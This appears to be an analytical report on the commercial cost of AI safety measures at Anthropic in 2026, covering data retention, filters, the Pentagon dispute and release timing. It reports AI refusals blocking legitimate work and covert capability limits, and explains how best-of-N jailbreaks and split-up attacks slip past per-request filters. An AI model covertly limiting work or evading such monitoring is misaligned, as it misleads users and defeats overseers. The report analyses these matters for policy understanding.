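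Spending is a better guide to where the work went. In October, business spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Customers also moved between Anthropic's models. Opus 5, which is smaller and cheaper than Fable, overtook it in business spending soon after launching in late July. Many buyers who found Fable too expensive or disliked its terms could therefore stay with Anthropic. They may have stayed because they trusted the company or because their engineers had built tools around Claude.

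### Regulated and unregulated buyers

If safety attracts customers, regulated buyers such as banks and hospitals should favour a safety-minded developer more than other companies do, whereas capability should attract any company that has a use for it. Kharazian said in TechCrunch's *Anthropic now has more business customers than OpenAI, according to Ramp data* (2026) that Anthropic had been ahead in groups with high adoption, "like finance, tech, professional services", while OpenAI kept a shrinking lead among other firms.

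Financial companies' preference for Anthropic fits the safety explanation, as does Salesforce's testimony that its financial and health care customers had pushed it towards Anthropic. But technology companies also preferred Anthropic, despite facing much less regulation, and health care, which is as heavily regulated as finance, was not among Kharazian's examples. The three groups all adopted AI early and employ many people who write code or analyse data. The financial companies that spend most in Ramp's data are also more likely to be start-ups than big banks.

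A better comparison would track both kinds of buyer before and after a new model's release. Suppose Anthropic's share rose from 20% to 35% among banks and from 20% to 30% among video game studios. Both groups were offered the same improvement, so the extra five points among banks would suggest that banks also valued something besides the improvement. Safety would be a likely reason, though banks might have more work that the new model does well. Ramp's published figures are not detailed enough for this comparison.

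Data on spending by department may become useful sooner. Customer service accounted for 13.3% of the spending Kharazian could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June. Reliability should matter more to customer service teams than to engineers, because a chatbot that invents a refund policy embarrasses the company in front of customers, while an engineer can often catch a coding mistake before anyone outside sees it. Kharazian expects customer service teams to choose cheaper and faster models. If they do so even when those models make more mistakes, that will be evidence against the idea that companies pay extra for constraints that protect them.

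### Developers with fewer constraints

If safety wins business, a developer that accepts fewer constraints should sell less than an equally capable rival. Two cases provide evidence about this prediction, although neither controls for differences in capability.

The share of American businesses that paid xAI rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October, with 2.2 points of that rise in October alone. Kharazian's colleagues found that it was the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. xAI is an imperfect example of an unconstrained developer, because it signed the safety chapter of the European code of practice. Still, its growth makes it unlikely that businesses avoid every developer without a reputation like Anthropic's. But in October xAI had about a seventh as many business customers as Anthropic, and a small company can grow quickly by winning the buyers who care least about safety.

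Chinese developers seem to fit the prediction better. Their best open-weight models are cheap and only months behind the American ones, but few American businesses pay to use them, and first-time buyers of AI still go to American developers. Kharazian expects American companies' advantages, including trust, to slow the spread of Chinese models. But that trust may have little to do with safety testing. American buyers may worry about where their data goes or about a future ban on Chinese technology, and they would have the same worries about a Chinese model that had passed every audit.

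Businesses that use model-serving platforms, where most Chinese models are available, seem to use them alongside Anthropic rather than instead of it. In June, 93.2% of these businesses also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median AI-spending business. Most plausibly, they give easy tasks to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Such a company chooses by task and price, and may use both highly constrained and lightly constrained developers.

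## The customer data rule that businesses rejected

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said it would keep every business customer's prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. The rule overrode existing zero data retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. It also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic sold only to approved partners. The terms for older Claude models did not change.

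Anthropic expected the rule to hurt sales. In June it said that retention "carries real costs" with customers, as quoted in Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an August risk report called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but warned of "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Few other cases show as clearly what happens when a developer accepts a constraint that protects the public but that it believes its customers will dislike.

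### Why monitoring needs stored records

A filter that reads one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or about what security tools can detect. An honest security engineer might ask either question, so only someone who sees both has much reason to suspect an attack.

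Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a filter stops 99% of these attempts, each independently of the others. With 300 variations, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Anyone who saw the 300 prompts together would recognise the attack. Under its earlier zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still kept the results of its safety filters, so it could count how often an account triggered them. But a spy who splits a job into innocent-looking prompts may never trigger a filter, and without the text of those prompts, nobody can later work out that they were parts of one attack.

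Stored records can also protect the customer. Anthropic reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some attempted misuse involved stolen business logins, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal activity. A bank would want to know if a thief was using its account, so the rule had some value to buyers even though its main purpose was to protect the public.

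### Why the customers objected

Most of the objections were about who held the records. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its customers, change its contracts and check the supplier's storage. Many regulated businesses also face strict rules on who may see privileged legal papers, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports.

Anthropic had tried to limit access to the stored conversations, which none of its staff could read by default. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. But a law firm may be unable to let even one outsider read a client's file. The system checks for signs of cyberattacks, among other things, so a firm defending an accused hacker might have some of its most confidential work flagged. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing,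 2026) discusses the further problem that Anthropic could hold flagged material for up to two years.

Customers who bought Claude through Amazon also objected to their data leaving AWS. Amazon told them in its launch notice that once they accepted retention, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", as quoted by TomAnthony in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. Many companies buy models through a cloud provider to keep data inside an environment they have already approved. By August, Anthropic stated in its documentation that retained data on Amazon's Bedrock service would stay in AWS.

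### Who stayed away, and what it cost

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model and that banks, health care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt it. Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found models with data retention difficult to use. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, which quoted him, called the rule a "big unforced error".

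The security chiefs of Databricks, a data software company, and Stripe, a payments company, praised the rule in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of Anthropic's June policy page. Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, so they show only that not every company rejected the rule. Stripe later endorsed the replacement too, because it let Stripe keep the logs in its own cloud account.

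Nobody appears to have published a figure for the business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule. Coverage of its prospectus gives total revenue and the effect of price cuts, but not the effect of the rule. Fable's small share of businesses' spending on Anthropic that summer could reflect the rule, the model's high price, or both. According to Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*, a US export order also took the model off the market from June 12 to July 1. That left only about nine weeks of sales before Anthropic announced new terms.

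The loss also depends on what the customers used instead. Suppose a bank would have spent $10 million a year on Fable. Anthropic loses $4 million in revenue if the bank instead spends $6 million on an older Claude model with zero data retention, and the full $10 million if it takes the work to OpenAI. The older models probably kept many customers from leaving, although Anthropic could not sell those customers its best product.

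Anthropic could estimate the loss from its own records by comparing how quickly businesses with zero-retention agreements adopted Fable with how quickly similar businesses without them did. The rule changed nothing for businesses without such agreements, and both groups faced the same price and export order. The comparison would be less useful after September 1, when Anthropic relaxed the rule, released Fable 5.1 and lowered the price of typical work by an estimated 25%.

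### From Anthropic's storage to the customer's

OpenAI announced an alternative first. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. The next day Reuters reported that Anthropic would still require 30 days of records but would let businesses keep them on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic had been developing this system for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce, so Anthropic did not start it in response to OpenAI's preview.

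Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. It had consulted customers including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on the system, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautioned that the feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. A small clinic might not have the staff to run such a system.

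On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Until that option was ready, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. The day after the report, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

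| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are | Who can read flagged material |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable | With Anthropic, or in the cloud provider's environment on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every option on | In the customer's own cloud account, under its own encryption keys | The customer's staff |
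| Temporary zero data retention on Fable | Nobody keeps them for routine monitoring | No routine review of stored text |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, as previewed | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the alert |

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any alert directly to the customer, whose staff decide whether it is a real problem. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data and pays staff to handle the alerts.

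Customers also lose some features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, they can't send new requests in large batches or use Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Those who use their own encryption keys can't require Fable to answer in a fixed data format. According to the same documentation, Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, even under zero-retention arrangements. A bank's lawyers would want to know how that fits with the promise that customers keep custody of their logs.

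### How much monitoring survives

The new system keeps most of the automated detection but gives the customer much more control over how to respond to an alert. It should work well against a thief using a company's stolen login, since the company has a strong incentive to act. It may work less well against a company that is misusing the model, or a dishonest employee who can influence the review. Anthropic still runs real-time filters and can enforce its usage policy, but its staff may no longer be able to read the conversations they would need to understand an alert.

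An attacker who uses several companies' accounts is also hard to detect, because each company holds only its own part of the evidence. Automated systems could in principle compare the parts without showing them to anyone. Anthropic has said detection requires comparing data across accounts, but it has not explained how far the new system can do this across separate customers.

The temporary exemption was a larger concession on safety. Anthropic had called stored records essential, then allowed eligible customers to use the same models without them while it finished the replacement. Anthropic kept real-time filters on, limited the exemption to customers' internal business applications, and could withdraw it. These customers were probably less likely than the average user to attack anyone, but someone who stole one of their logins could have spread an attack over many requests with less chance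 of detection.

The 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, who have little power to negotiate.

### What rivals required

Anthropic had warned that the rule would be more costly if competitors did not adopt it, and OpenAI did not adopt it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised eligible API customers that it would continue to keep no copy of their prompts and answers, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. A bank that could not accept Anthropic's terms could therefore still buy a frontier model elsewhere.

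The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that, until the new system arrived, OpenAI checked these customers' interactions for safety one at a time. OpenAI was therefore selling without the kind of detection that Anthropic considered essential. Both companies may have judged their own products correctly, because Ramp considered Fable more capable than OpenAI's model at the time, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. But OpenAI acknowledged that its models were also reaching the point where single-request checks would miss serious risks.

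Google's position is less clear. Constellation Research wrote that OpenAI "and rivals" had stuck with zero data retention but did not name the rivals, and Google does not appear to have announced a rule for Gemini like Anthropic's. Open-weight models that a company runs on its own machines offer more privacy than any of these arrangements, but the developer does not monitor their use.

### Filters that block legitimate work

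Fable's safety filters could also cost Anthropic business. They can block requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester.

Even a low intervention rate can affect many honest users. Suppose the filters intervene in 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and one of the 1,000 is malicious. Even if the filters catch that one, the other 39 interventions, or 97.5%, affect legitimate work. Anthropic has not published the real proportion. Sending a request to an older model is less disruptive than refusing it, but the customer still gets a weaker answer.

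The average also hides large differences between customers. If security companies and biology laboratories account for 4% of sessions and the filters intervene in half of those, these customers add only two percentage points to the overall rate. An accounting firm might never notice the filters, while a company that tests its clients' computer systems for weaknesses might find Fable unusable. Anthropic has responded by offering vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences a version of Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards. This recovers some sales, but Anthropic has to pay for the vetting and small customers may not qualify.

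Hidden limits can do further damage. Anthropic retreated from covert limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities in the week of the model's launch, after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Customers who know that a filter has intervened can appeal or use another model, but those who don't know may conclude that the model is bad at the task or waste days looking for a mistake in their own work.

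When Anthropic announced the September changes, it said it was responding to customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". The filters were evidently a significant complaint, but there is no public estimate of the sales Anthropic lost because of them.

### Punishment or better design

Levie's prediction fits the view that buyers punished Anthropic for a safety measure. Customers could use a rival that kept no records, some avoided Fable, and Anthropic backed down before it had a replacement for the measure ready. On this view, a developer that protects the public in ways that disadvantage its customers will lose business until it stops.

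The details of the settlement suggest instead that customers objected much more to Anthropic holding their data than to the monitoring itself. They helped design a system that still searches their traffic, and those who adopt it will pay for storage and for staff to review alerts. Some may also buy more as a result. One executive quoted in Anthropic's announcement said the safeguards allowed their firm to use AI in areas where it previously could not. Because these customers had reason to praise a supplier they wanted to keep using, their willingness to take on costs is better evidence than what they said.

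Even so, the outcome does not show that buyers will pay a developer to protect the public. Anthropic paid to develop the system and gets no direct payment for it. Customers accepted monitoring once it protected their own accounts and left them in control of the results, which made it much closer to a constraint that protects buyers.

Anthropic might have avoided most of the dispute by building the new system before releasing Fable. But it would then have had to either delay its best model by several months or sell it without monitoring it considered essential. The sales Anthropic lost to the retention rule were partly in exchange for releasing the model sooner.

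## The dispute over military use of Claude

Businesses that disliked Anthropic's data rule could only buy a different model, but a government can also tell other organisations not to buy from Anthropic. The US government did this in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. The dispute is therefore a test of how much a use restriction costs a supplier when the customer can punish it.

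### The two restrictions

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under terms that restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That September it insisted on being allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two, according to its court petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises.

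According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, where they would endanger American troops and civilians, and mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The weapons restriction would partly protect the buyer's own soldiers, although the buyer had not asked for that protection, and the surveillance restriction protects the public. Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, neither restriction had affected a single government mission. If so, the two sides were arguing about future uses and who should decide on them.

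In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to the appeals court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported.

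Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars or discourages the use of a supplier's products in defence work. The government had historically reserved the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*). On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the change, so it was prepared to give up revenue from the Pentagon before losing it as a customer.

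### Why the Pentagon saw a security risk

The government argued that a supplier able to change or limit a model is itself a risk. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, pointed to Anthropic's power to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

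Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on classified systems. This answers the concern that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely, but the company also shapes each new version through training, and the military needs new versions. The appeals court accepted that argument in September, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

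According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement about missions only if the refusals were unrelated to the two disputed restrictions or did not affect a mission. But a commander may not care which restriction caused a refusal.

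Poor auditability strengthened the government's case. Its lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If an independent tester could show that a new version contained no hidden limits, the Pentagon would have less need to trust the developer. But opacity alone cannot explain why the Pentagon treated Anthropic differently, since every frontier developer can retrain its models and the Pentagon was willing to buy from OpenAI.

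Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a company may decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work. Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein, two lawyers quoted by Nolan, also asked how a product could need emergency exclusion and yet be safe to use for another six months.

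### The losses Anthropic forecast

Anthropic sued on March 9, and three of its executives described the expected damage in court filings. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published Reuters' list of their claims.

| Business at risk | What the executives claimed |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
| All work carried out for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk |
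| Defence contractors and others dependent on the Pentagon | Loss of 50% to 100% of the revenue they bring in |
| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million of expected annual recurring revenue could shrink or disappear |
| A Food and Drug Administration project | A partner switched to a rival model, ending an expected $100 million or more in sales |
| Financial institutions | Negotiations worth about $180 million disrupted |
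| Other named deals | One $15 million contract paused, and a financial technology customer cut a $10 million contract to $5 million |
| The whole company | 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars" |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. At a hearing the next day, Anthropic's lawyer also said that a $50 million negotiation with a financial company had been paused and that a drug company wanted its contract shortened by ten months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

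Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a court for an urgent order. It had to persuade the judge that waiting would do it serious harm, so it had a reason to choose the highest estimates it could defend. The named deals are better evidence than the totals, but only some were definite losses. A paused negotiation can resume, and the $100 million was revenue that Anthropic hoped to earn. The halved contract is the most convincing example because the customer gave the dispute as its reason, but it is also one of the smallest.

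Anthropic's lawyer said the damage in 2026 could range from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, depending largely on how customers understood the ban. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said he had adjusted his company-wide estimate for the chance that a customer would "take a maximal reading", which presumably meant avoiding Claude altogether to be safe.

Anthropic had been giving customers a calmer message. On March 5, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Both messages could be accurate, since customers may leave out of fear even when the law lets them stay, and more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts. Still, the company had an interest in reassuring its customers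 and alarming the judge.

### What happened to sales

Customers did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion, more than seven times its total for 2025. In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's count of American business customers.

Such fast growth can hide a large loss. If the dispute cost Anthropic $3 billion over those nine months, the company would otherwise have earned $36.3 billion, but nobody could tell from its accounts. The loss would have looked much more serious in March. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in February at roughly $14 billion. At that rate, $3 billion was about a fifth of a year's sales, but it was only 9% of what the company went on to earn by the end of September.

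The full penalty also lasted less than a month, so growth does not prove the forecast wrong. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the supply-chain label. Rao had said the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse" if the government's actions stood, and most of the wider ban did not. Another version of the label, under a different law, still kept Claude out of Pentagon work.

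Anthropic's shortage of computing power that spring may also have limited its losses from the dispute. If a bank dropped a contract, Anthropic could have sold the same capacity to another customer and might have lost very little revenue that quarter. A developer with spare capacity would have lost all the revenue from that contract.

The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026). But contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*, 2026). Even the $500 million that Anthropic had expected from the public sector would be about 1.5% of its sales for the nine months. Anthropic may lose more later, because it had projected that its public-sector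 business would grow to multiple billions of dollars within five years.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Investors can sue a company that describes a loss as merely possible when it has already happened. The wording therefore suggests that by October Anthropic had not identified a material loss, although it may have been unable to measure one.

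In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label and described the stakes for Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The accounts fit that description better than they fit the highest forecast, partly because Lin's order limited the harm.

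### What Anthropic gained

The clearest gain was among consumers. Bloomberg Government reported that they drove "unprecedented demand" for Claude in a show of support in the days after the government first announced the designation. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of them paid or how long they stayed. Replacing the $150 million in Pentagon revenue that Anthropic expected to lose would take 625,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. A product with tens of millions of users could gain that many, but many people who download an app in protest will never pay for it.

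There is less evidence of gains among businesses. Anthropic's share of business customers grew after February, and some of the new customers may have admired the stand, but no large company appears to have publicly cited it as a reason for buying Claude. Companies that approved may have kept quiet because the president had just attacked Anthropic.

Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a letter to the court. Anthropic competes to hire people like them, so the letter makes it more plausible that the stand helped with recruitment. But signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and Anthropic has not released figures on applications or hires that would show an effect.

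### What rivals agreed to

In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would equal only 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer that kept its Pentagon business therefore gained little immediate revenue compared with what frontier developers now earn from business customers. It mainly gained access to future defence work and the government's goodwill.

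OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified network within hours of Anthropic's talks breaking down. According to Nolan, OpenAI seemed to accept the contract without the limits Anthropic had demanded, but said that other contractual and technical safeguards would restrict the same uses in practice. Critics doubted that the wording offered real protection. OpenAI acknowledged that the announcement had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said it was renegotiating some terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was working to add guardrails on surveillance.

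If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted much the same limits from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic. It would then have objected less to the limits than to a private company's contractual right to enforce them, and a developer could avoid most of the financial cost by building its limits into the product. If the critics are right, OpenAI won the business by giving up those limits. The public cannot easily tell which account is true, because the work is classified.

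Less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth's January instruction applied to the Pentagon's AI contracts generally, so both companies faced the same demand. By June the Pentagon was promising its forces "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" from several suppliers. Competition made Anthropic's refusal less effective and more expensive, because the Pentagon could replace Claude with models whose developers had accepted its terms.

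### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. She called the evidence the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military work.

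The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that a supplier can pose this risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

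Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, noted that the same law lists acts such as sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. She argued that "manipulate", appearing alongside these acts, should mean something deliberate and deceptive, which does not describe a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that any developer that replaced Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a national security threat.

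The two rulings are compatible on the wording of the law, since the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute in her case. The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive, because Lin found retaliation for criticism and the appeals court found a disagreement over a contract.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less procedural protection than a suspected foreign terrorist organisation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that the case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels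 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the label remains in force, as does Lin's ruling against the other measures.

### Losing a customer and facing a penalty

Google gave up some revenue in 2018 when it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon found other suppliers, but the refusal did not shut Google out of government work. Four years later, the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

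Anthropic faced a wider penalty because the government also put pressure on other buyers. A developer deciding whether to refuse a government's terms can estimate the cost like this:

expected cost = direct loss + (chance of a penalty × loss from the penalty)

Suppose refusing would cost a developer $300 million in direct sales and carry a 20% chance of a penalty that costs $3 billion in sales elsewhere. The expected cost is $900 million ($300 million plus 20% of $3 billion), or three times the direct loss. American developers can no longer treat the chance of such a penalty as close to zero, as they reasonably could before 2026, when the government had never publicly applied the label to an American company.

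Some of the penalty comes from customers' caution. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor with both military and civilian customers might find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove which projects use it, which would give a narrower legal order much of the effect of a total ban. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

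A government has other ways to hurt a supplier. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It listed investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff as possible consequences. It also said it expects to continue its political advocacy. Anthropic had already experienced some of what it described by then, so the warning went beyond the remote dangers that companies routinely list in a prospectus.

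Political relations can also improve faster than court cases are resolved. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic was back in Trump's favour (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief*, 2026). A senior Pentagon official then reaffirmed the ban (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). At the end of that month, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, Trump and Amodei signed the White House safety accord. A bank considering a three-year contract with Anthropic has to guess which part of the government will prevail, and it may ask for a discount or the right to end the contract early.

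The risk extends beyond contract terms, because the appeals court treated the behaviour that a developer trains into its model as a possible supply-chain risk. OpenAI relies partly on technical safeguards to restrict military uses. If those safeguards block something the Pentagon wants, the court's reasoning could apply to OpenAI despite the terms it accepted. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the Pentagon test each new version and by agreeing in advance on what the model will refuse. Testing would make the limits easier to see, but it would not help if the Pentagon objected to having any limits.

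The cost of refusing also depends on how much else a developer sells. Anthropic could turn down a customer that provided less than 1% of its revenue, at a time when demand for Claude exceeded supply. A start-up that earned half its revenue from defence work might not survive the same decision. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business. If xAI imposed a restriction that the Pentagon disliked, it would risk SpaceX's rocket launches and satellite contracts as well as AI sales.

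## What delayed and limited releases cost

A developer that delays a model can lose customers to rivals that release a better one first. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress, and reported that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Delaying those models for safety would probably have lost Anthropic a smaller share of its revenue than that, because many of the customers who paid for them had been paying for older Claude models shortly before and would likely have continued to do so.

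### How fast customers move

Between the start of 2026 and September 22, Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six, a combined average of one every 19 days, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Ten large Chinese developers released at least 28 more. Anthropic released a new model every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days in the second. On September 22 it released Opus 5.5 at 40% below its predecessor's price, and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models at half the previous price. A developer that postponed a launch from that week to late November would have had to compete with newer and cheaper models.

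Many customers switch to new models soon after release. Tunguz's *The AI Colander*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that the average frontier model stays in first place for 41 days. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported that models have a half-life of six weeks on Vercel's service, which routes software developers' requests to hundreds of AI models, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. OpenAI's share of spending on the service grew quickly after the company updated its models, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*.

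Other figures suggest that many customers don't need the best models immediately. Tunguz found that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, another routing service, went to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these had about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the cost of Claude Fable 5. Spending is more concentrated on the top models than usage is. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in late November, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. A delay therefore threatens the expensive part of the market, which Anthropic and OpenAI depend on.

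People who use routing services can change models easily, so they probably switch more often than the average company. Rolfes argued that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was so embedded in companies' software pipelines and compliance systems that swapping the model would not displace it. He estimated the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months, which looks too long compared with Tunguz's 41 days. He could still be right that switching is difficult, which would mean that a late model loses fewer customers than the rankings suggest.

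### What a delay costs in sales

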